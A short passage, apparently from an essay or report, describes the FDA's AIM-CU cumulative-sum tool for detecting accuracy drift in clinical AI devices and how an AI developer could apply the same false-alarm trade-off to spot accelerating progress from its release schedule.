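The nearest working example is in medicine. At a conference of the optics society SPIE, researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration presented *AIM-CU*, a cumulative-sum tool for detecting when an AI device in clinical use has become less accurate. The small number of data points is less of a problem there because a hospital may collect new results every day. Users choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool calculates the settings and the expected delay. An AI developer could make the same calculation from its release schedule, but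 it would have to decide how many unnecessary investigations it would accept to learn of a real acceleration a few months sooner.
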